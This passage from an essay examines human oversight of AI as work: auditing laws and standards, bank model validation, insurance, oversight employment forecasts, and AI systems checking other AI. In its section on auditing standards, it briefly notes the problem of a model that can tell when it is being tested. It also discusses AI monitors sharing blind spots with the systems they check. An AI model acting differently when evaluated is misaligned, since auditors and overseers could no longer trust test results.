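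The inspector should also speak to reviewers without their managers, and ask when someone last stopped the system and how the company reacted. For AI systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, the 2026 regulation allows officials to enter business premises, copy records and question staff. The office can also appoint independent experts and auditors. These powers let an inspector examine how oversight works in practice as well as the company's written procedures.

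### How banks came to employ model validators

Banks use mathematical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose on their investments. American bank regulators published guidance on checking these models in 2000. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued much fuller guidance, known as SR 11-7. The two agencies expected banks to have models validated by people who neither built nor relied on them.

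The regulators asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people able to find a model's weaknesses and get them corrected. Validators needed the right incentives, enough technical knowledge and enough influence for others to act on their findings. Bank examiners reviewed the validators' work, so a bank that neglected validation risked trouble with its regulator. This gave large banks a lasting reason to employ specialists to find fault with their colleagues' models.

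Validators usually work for the bank they are checking. They can see its data and learn its business, which an outsider might struggle to do in a few weeks. But they depend on the bank for their pay and promotion, and a trading desk that earns millions may have more influence with senior managers than they do.

JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses show how validation can fail. In January 2012 the bank's model reviewers approved a new way of calculating how much a London-based trading portfolio might lose, which roughly halved the estimated risk. Staff did the calculation in spreadsheets, copying data between them by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The error made markets look less volatile than they were. JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on the portfolio that year, though the model was only one of several causes.

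The reviewers had the right job title and belonged to a separate group, yet they approved a fragile model that the traders' unit wanted quickly. The insurer should therefore have its agent tested by someone who does not report to the executive whose budget depends on the agent's release, and it should let that tester delay the release.

### How financial auditors depend on their clients

American law created much of the demand for financial auditors. After the 1929 stock market crash, the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934 led to a requirement that companies selling shares to the public have independent accountants check their accounts. Investors benefit from the audit, but the company pays for it, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client.

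In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts and losses, and both firms collapsed after the fraud came out. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also had a committee of the company's board, rather than its managers, choose the auditor, and it created a public body, the PCAOB, to inspect auditors.

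Under these reforms, the client still paid the auditor, and audits didn't become dependable. In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB estimated that in 46% of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB picks many of these audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Insufficient evidence also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Still, financial auditing has detailed standards and almost a century of practice in its modern form, and AI auditing has neither.

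Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a new auditing arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Some plants continued to choose and pay their own auditor. For others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had some measurements repeated. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

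The Illinois law adopts some lessons from accounting. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. The law doesn't require auditors to rotate, and it doesn't provide for repeat audits to check their work. A state that wanted auditors to be more independent could collect the fees and assign the auditors itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

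Access is another difficulty. The auditor is entitled to all the material reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may require people to read it on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. Some of these restrictions are justified, since a leaked model or instructions for a cyberattack could do great harm. But an auditor who can't keep notes will find it harder to defend a critical finding months later.

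### The AI audit and assurance trade

Companies sell audits, tests and certificates for AI systems, an industry the British government calls "AI assurance". The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that 524 UK firms supplied these services, employing 12,572 people and generating about £1 billion.

Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance. The rest included consultancies and technology companies that offered it alongside other products, so the totals depend heavily on how the researchers divided each firm's work. Some AI assurance is software, such as tools that detect drops in accuracy. The number of people who conduct independent audits must be much smaller than 12,572.

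Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains how an AI audit differs from familiar financial, privacy and security audits. An AI auditor has to assess judgments about how safe a model is and whether the developer's precautions work. An accountant can ask a bank to confirm how much money a company holds, but nobody can confirm that a model would never help someone make a weapon.

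Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. General auditing standards cover matters such as sampling and conflicts of interest, but not how many failed attempts to elicit a dangerous ability are enough to show that a model lacks it, or what to do about a model that can tell when it is being tested. The first auditors will therefore have to develop some of the standards during their audits.

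The most relevant international standard is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) covers the competence and impartiality of the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. The insurer could earn a certificate by setting objectives, assigning responsibilities and reviewing its own performance. The certificate would be some evidence that the company is organised, but its agent could still get 2% of claims wrong.

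Individual AI auditors and reviewers need no licence, unlike people in some older supervisory jobs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, licenses each person who operates a reactor's controls, and operators must pass a practical test every year to keep working. A similar licence for AI reviewers would make little sense now, since judging a mammogram and judging a roof claim require different knowledge. A licence for auditors is more plausible, but examiners would first need to agree on what a competent auditor does. In a 2025 plan for the industry, the British government chose to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills, which could later support certification.

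Requiring audits doesn't guarantee that companies will publish them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain automated hiring tools independently audited for bias and to post the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit results for only 18.

Many of the other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Each employer judges whether its own tool does so, and can conclude that it needs no audit because a recruiter makes the final choice, even if the recruiter nearly always follows the tool's ranking. This resembles the problem Green described, because the system gets less scrutiny when a person is involved. A better rule would require the audit first and let the auditor judge how much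 the recruiter adds.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can give companies a reason to check AI output even where no law requires it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the company responsible for everything on its website. The damages were only about C$650, but the same error repeated to thousands of customers could become expensive.

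New EU rules will make it easier to claim compensation from makers of faulty software, including AI systems. They cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for a purely financial loss. Someone injured by a faulty medical AI system could therefore seek compensation under them, but a customer whose insurer wrongly refused a claim would have to rely on contract law or a complaints body. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case under the Illinois law. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

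Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become evidence against them in court or show regulators where to investigate, and suggests they consider legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers confidential. If a company measures its reviewers' catch rate and finds that they miss 30% of faults, it has a record it may have to hand over, while a rival that never measured has none. Legislators could reduce this problem by treating the failure to measure as worse than an honest, mediocre result.

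Liability insurers already inspect factories and charge less to insure those with sprinklers. They could similarly charge less to insure AI systems that have tested reviewers and a working stop button. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian firm, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Somebody has to do that assessment, so this kind of insurance creates work for testers and auditors without any new law.

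Other insurers have been withdrawing cover for AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses, starting in January 2026, that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. AI is difficult to insure partly because many companies use the same few models, so they can all suffer the same failure at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million AI loss in a given year. On average it pays out $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, its annual payout will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If every company uses the same model and they all have losses at the same time, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Better reviewers at one company would reduce that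 company's losses, but the insurer would also want to know which model each customer uses and whether the customers' reviewers tend to miss the same faults.

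## Whether the work will grow

The amount of oversight work depends on how much AI systems produce, how much of it needs a person's attention, and how long that takes:

oversight labour = AI output × share of outputs needing a person × time per case

If output grows tenfold while human time per output falls by 95%, total human time halves, because 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Under the insurer's selective plan, reviewers spend 133 hours a day on 10,000 drafts, an average of 48 seconds each. The table shows what happens if the agent's work grows to 100,000 drafts a day.

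| Fall in human time per draft | Hours a day | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,333 | 223 |
| 80% | 267 | 45 |
| 90% | 133 | 23 |
| 95% | 67 | 12 |
| 99% | 13 | 3 |

Two smaller changes can together produce a 95% fall in human time per draft. The insurer now reviews 15% of drafts, for an average of just over five minutes each. The time would fall by 95% if the insurer reviewed only 3% of drafts and better tools cut each review to a quarter of its current length.

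Output may not grow tenfold, either. The number of claims the insurer receives depends mostly on the weather and how many customers it has, so deciding claims more cheaply doesn't create more of them. Demand for software has no such limit, because people can always think of another program they want.

Oversight jobs can also increase while total employment falls. Deciding 10,000 claims a day by hand took 3,333 hours, which required about 556 handlers on duty. The insurer has created 23 reviewing jobs, but it now needs more than 500 fewer people to do the original work.

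### Forecasts that control will become most of the job

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing percentage of jobs and tasks will involve controlling AI. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution, before which most work was manual. Factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots, manage quality checks and respond to breakdowns, as well as doing tasks that machines still can't. They also expect people to spend more time specifying what they want from AI systems, which is surprisingly hard, as it is when outsourcing a software project.

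The factory analogy supports a prediction about what jobs will consist of, but not about how many there will be. American factories employed about 19.5 million people in 1979 and fewer than 13 million in 2024, although they produced more. Checking can also become a larger share of the work while taking fewer hours. Suppose a department spends 90 hours a week writing reports and 10 checking them, and AI reduces these to 10 and 8. Checking rises from 10% of the work to 44%, but takes two fewer hours a week.

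Narayanan developed the forecast in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July. He argued that effort is shifting from building AI systems to evaluating them, and compared this with the history of boats. Rowers used to steer as well as row, but once engines replaced rowing, ships took on specialised crew for navigation and control. Similarly, he said, each advance in general-purpose AI models creates demand for new evaluations in law, journalism and other fields.

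Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. Writing and debugging were perhaps a third of the work before AI. Even if AI did all the writing and debugging, each project would still need two-thirds of the labour, so 50% more projects would keep everyone employed. He thinks the other two parts may also be expanding.

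He also gives examples of cheaper production leading to more employment. The number of software engineers has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000 since the days of machine code. Radiology employment has grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted, a decade ago, that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. But American banks have cut teller jobs heavily since about 2010 as customers moved online, which shows that employment can grow for decades after a technology arrives and then fall.

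The share of outputs that a person needs to check depends on how AI systems fail as well as how often. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes getting the same result each time and recognising a failed attempt. If an agent with 70% accuracy always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can stop checking those. If it instead has a 30% chance of failing at any task, the company has to keep checking all of them. Slow progress on reliability therefore helps preserve oversight jobs even as models become much more capable.

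### Cheap to produce, expensive to check

Catalini and colleagues predict that checking will become the scarce part of production. Their economic model compares two costs for each task, which in simplified form are:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power and knowledge

cost to check = expert's wage × time until the outcome is clear / expert's experience

Doubling computing power halves the cost of automation, and companies can keep buying more computing power. People gain experience slowly, and the total supply of experience may shrink if beginners no longer get practice. The cost of human checking therefore falls more slowly and can even rise. If an expert with twice the experience works twice as fast but earns 2.8 times the wage, each check costs 40% more.

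In the model, companies automate a task when a machine costs less than a person, and check the result when they can afford to. These two conditions divide work into four zones, shown here with examples from insurance.

| Zone | Automating | Checking | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Cheap | Affordable | Paying a windscreen claim that matches an invoice |
| Runaway risk | Cheap | Too expensive | Pricing a policy whose losses may take 20 years to appear |
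| Human artisan | Expensive | Affordable | Repairing a burst pipe |
| Pure tacit | Expensive | Too expensive | Deciding whether to expand into another country |

Suppose AI can cheaply do 40% of all tasks, and companies can afford to check half of all tasks, regardless of how hard they are to automate. Then 20% of tasks are in the safe zone, where people check the AI's work, and 20% are in the risky zone, where nobody does. If automation spreads to 80% of tasks, each zone doubles to 40%, so people have twice as much AI work to check, but the amount that goes unchecked also doubles.

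Catalini and colleagues' model is thus a better argument that checking will be valuable than that companies will employ many more checkers. They expect companies to hire experts where failures are expensive for the company, as in health care and finance. Even there, the experts will be able to check only samples of AI output, because their number can't grow as fast as the output. They expect a company to use AI without expert checks when the checks are expensive and failures would cost it little. They think the best experts may end up in a few large firms that guarantee the work of AI agents. Laws that require oversight or make companies pay for harm would increase the budget for checking.

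The time until an outcome is clear does not measure labour well. A start-up investment may take ten years to succeed or fail, but nobody spends all ten years checking it. Catalini and colleagues include the delay because someone is responsible for the result throughout. This responsibility has a real cost, but much of it comes from bearing risk, which a company can cover with capital instead of staff.

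### AI systems that check other AI systems

The cost of a human check matters less if an AI system can do the checking. Catalini and colleagues extend their model to include this possibility. The company pays for either a human check or an AI check, whichever is cheaper, and the AI check eventually becomes cheaper because its cost falls as computing power grows. Anthropic's classifier has already done better than human testers at spotting dangerous commands.

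Their objection, as with alignment, is that an AI checker may share blind spots with the system it checks. Suppose the insurer installs an AI checker that looks up policy wordings in the same faulty way as the agent did before its repair. It catches 90% of ordinary faults but none of the 40 daily refusals based on the wrong wording. It would stop 144 of the 200 faulty drafts, while the human reviewers stop 140 and also miss 28 of the 40 refusals. The blind spot is a good reason to distrust the AI checker, but the insurer might still replace the reviewers with it.

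A company can also use a checker that differs from the system it checks. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable but less reliable ones. At the insurer, a short program that compares dates could catch most of the wrong-wording refusals. Catalini and colleagues accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs and predicted protein structures, are easy to verify.

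These answers work less well when nobody knows what the blind spot is. To find it, someone has to take a random sample of claims and decide them from the original files. This creates work for people, but the work doesn't grow in proportion to output. Estimating a fault rate to a given precision takes about the same number of claims whether the agent decides 10,000 a day or 100,000. If the sample is 3,000 claims and each takes 20 minutes, testing takes 1,000 hours in both cases.

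The amount of evaluation work depends much more on how many different agents a company uses and how often it changes them than on how many tasks the agents handle. This fits Narayanan's point that new uses of AI create demand for evaluation. But if an insurer gave the same agent ten times as many similar claims, it would hardly need any more evaluators.

### Companies that stop checking

A company may reasonably check fewer of its AI system's drafts because the system has improved. Suppose each fault in a certain type of claim costs an insurer $1,000, each check costs $3, and checks catch 70% of faults. Checking every draft then saves money only if more than about 0.43% of drafts are faulty. If a new model reduces the fault rate from 2% to 0.4%, the insurer should go back to checking a sample, and the reviewers lose most of that work even though no AI system has taken it over.

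Companies also have a reason to skip worthwhile checks when others bear most of the loss. If customers bear $900 of the $1,000 loss, a check at the original 2% fault rate prevents $14 of harm on average but saves the insurer only $1.40. The check costs $3, so the insurer saves money by skipping it. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies will do too little checking for this reason. They add that some benefits of good checking, such as better tools and shared knowledge about safety, go to other companies that didn't pay for it.

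Catalini and colleagues could therefore be right that more checking is needed, even if few companies hire anyone to do it. An employment forecast has to account for who pays for mistakes as well as how many there are.

### Laboratories that want to automate research

Some AI companies want AI systems to build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If the companies succeed, AI may take over much of the testing, debugging and alignment research that people now do, and perhaps the simpler review work too.

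Narayanan takes this aim seriously but doubts that a laboratory breakthrough would quickly put everyone out of work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he predicts that AI will first improve itself in easily measured ways, such as speed and efficiency. He thinks evaluation will take longer to automate because people have to judge which properties of an AI system are desirable. He also warns against automating peer review, since this would let AI systems determine the direction of research.

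*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, draws a different lesson from chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one person and one computer. He argued until at least 2017 that such teams could beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to the reply, the human partner had become useless by around 2013.

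Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the computer's advantage in chess to speed, which they consider unimportant in most work. The reply gives counterexamples that don't depend on speed, such as predicting protein structures, where human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. AI systems have also advanced quickly in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

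An experiment or a computer program can establish whether the answer is right in chess games, protein structures and proofs. These examples are strong evidence that people will lose work checking technical results. They are weaker evidence about work in which human judgment sets the standard, such as deciding whether a letter to a bereaved customer is considerate enough, which no program can settle.

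AI hasn't yet removed people from programming at the laboratories. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported in October that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure counts the changes that involve a person, and the time people spend on them could have fallen much further. For example, if every change once took a person two hours, and now 88% of changes take 15 minutes and the rest take none, the average human time per change has fallen by 89%. Steering also includes telling an agent what to build, so only part of it is oversight.

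### When output outgrows the people who check it

Organisations can increase their use of AI faster than they can train reviewers. Gan gives a formula for the share of output they can check in the meantime:

share checked = *m* + (1 − *m*) × (human time available / human time needed)

Here *m* is the share that software can check. The formula applies until people have enough time for the organisation to check everything.

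In Gan's example, software can check 20% of outputs and people have time for half of the rest. The organisation therefore checks 60% of its output:

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6

If output doubles and the number of checkers stays the same, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 40%:

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.25) = 0.4

With 100 outputs, software checks 20, people check 40 and nobody checks the other 40. With 200, software checks 40, people still check 40, and 120 go unchecked. More output has increased the need for checkers but not the amount of checking they do. The organisation could check 60% of outputs again by doubling its staff of checkers. It could also do so without hiring anyone, by extending automatic checks from 20% of outputs to 40%, so that software checks 80 and people still check 40.

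Gan examines the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference that did find more people to review its papers. ICLR reviewed 1,565 papers in 2019 and 19,474 in 2026, and the number of reviews grew 16-fold. Papers averaged three reviews each in 2019 and have averaged about four since 2021.

Since 2025, ICLR has required every submission to have an author who is registered to review, which has helped it handle a huge increase in checking. Conference reviewing is generally unpaid, so the increase created practically no jobs. A company could similarly tell its claims handlers to review an AI agent's drafts on top of their other work.

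The average length of a review fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, although reviews were even shorter in 2019. Reviewers' average confidence in their assessments fell from 3.77 to 3.62 out of 5. Most of that fall had happened by the 2023 conference, too early for ChatGPT to explain it. Gan doesn't claim that AI caused the changes, and the number of submissions was already growing rapidly before chatbots could help people write papers.

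He also found that about 52% of submissions made claims that someone could in principle test by re-running code. ICLR doesn't re-run the code, so its reviewers judge those papers by reading them, as they do the rest. An organisation may therefore keep relying on people for some time after software could do part of the checking.

### Employment in producing and judging

Gan also looked in American employment data for a shift from producing work to judging it. He used AI to score 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, by how much each task involves producing something rather than evaluating it. Four people independently scored 200 of the tasks. The AI scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of the four, where 1 is the maximum. The four people's scores differed from one another by about 24 points out of 100 on average, so the categories are far from precise.

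White-collar occupations that involve more producing have grown more slowly since 2012. Between 2022 and 2025, an occupation that scored ten points higher on producing grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly. But the gap was about the same in 2016–2019, before ChatGPT, and Gan found no break in the trend after 2022. His method could detect only a large change, so AI may have had a moderate effect that he couldn't detect.

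The gap is mostly between broad groups of occupations, such as office support on one side and health care or management on the other. When Gan compared occupations within the same group, his estimate for 2019–2025 shrank by four-fifths and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Rising demand for nurses, teachers and managers could produce this pattern even if AI had no effect.

One of Gan's results looks more like an effect of AI. Employment fell by 4.6% between 2022 and 2025 in occupations with a lot of producing and heavy use of Claude, while it grew by 6.9% in occupations with little of either. But the data on Claude use begin in December 2024, so they don't show which occupations had adopted AI before employment changed. Average wages also rose faster in occupations with more producing, which is odd if employers simply wanted less of that work. Gan suggests several explanations,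 including that lower-paid workers left first.

Even a clear shift towards judging would not show that oversight of AI is growing. Credit analysts, who judge borrowers, and financial examiners, who judge banks, would count towards the trend even if they never saw an AI system's output.

### What job advertisements can show

Job counts should provide more direct evidence, but the largest ones mix oversight with other work. Shapero, LinkedIn's chief operating officer, reports in *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data* that AI created 1.3 million new roles worldwide in two years. His examples are AI engineers, forward-deployed engineers (who adapt a product to a customer's needs) and data annotators. Of these, only the annotators clearly do oversight work, and he doesn't say how many there are.

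Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026), which draws on a large collection of job advertisements, reports that 2.5% of US postings mention an AI skill, 55% more than a year earlier. Skills related to AI agents appeared in 0.23% of postings in 2025, or nearly 90,000, compared with 0.06% in 2024. The most common specialised skill in AI postings was the programming language Python. These figures show that employers want people who can work with AI, but they cover any AI skill, so they don't separate jobs building a claims agent, for example, from jobs checking its decisions.

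Counts of oversight titles are much smaller. Gupta and Kumar found about 1,500 American listings for "AI Reviewer" on the job site Indeed in early 2026. The insurer would need about 118 reviewers for full review, so 1,500 would be enough for only about 13 companies like it.

There could still be many more reviewers than listings with that title, because companies can add checking to existing jobs. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) studied about 9.4 million American job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. They used AI to identify the tasks in each posting and estimate how many of them generative AI could speed up substantially.

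From late 2023, employers' postings contained fewer such tasks. Advertising different kinds of jobs accounted for 52% of the decline, and changing the tasks within the same kinds of jobs accounted for about 39%. A count of job titles wouldn't show the second change. Wang and colleagues don't measure how many of the new tasks involve checking AI, so their study shows only that oversight work could be hidden in ordinary jobs.

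### What happened to translators

Translators have been correcting machine drafts for longer than most office workers have. As machine translation improved, agencies began to offer many of them "post-editing" work, in which the translator compares the machine's version with the original and corrects it. By 2017 the job had its own international standard.

Narayanan finds the history of translation encouraging. He says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that AI was almost as good as human translators nearly a decade ago, yet their employment has remained more or less stable. One reason he gives is that there is practically no limit to how much people could translate, or into how many languages. If post-editing takes half as long as translating from scratch, the same number of translators is needed when the amount of translation doubles.

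The Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which he wrote with Kapoor the year before, instead lists translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. Stable employment can hide losses if employment would otherwise have grown. *Lost in Translation* (2025), by Frey and Llanos-Paredes, compared American regions with different levels of machine-translation use and estimated that the technology had prevented about 28,000 new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. Wang and colleagues also cite studies of online freelancers that found generative AI generally reduced demand or earnings for work such as writing and translation.

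Pay can fall even when employment doesn't. Suppose a translator charges 12 cents a word and translates 300 words an hour, earning $36 an hour. If an agency pays six cents a word for post-editing machine translations, she has to correct 600 words an hour to earn the same. She can do that with a good draft, but a bad one may take as long to fix as translating from scratch. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 43% of translators said generative AI had reduced the value of their income. People who had lost income may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

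Post-editing has lasted for years after machines became good at producing drafts, so claims reviewers' work won't necessarily disappear as soon as the agent becomes accurate. But post-editing has lasted better for some kinds of text than for others. Tourists now read machine-translated menus that nobody has checked, while a drug company still has good reason to pay someone to check the dosage instructions in a patient leaflet. The insurer could likewise stop having people review windscreen claims within a few years, even if refusals of house-fire claims need a human reviewer for much longer.
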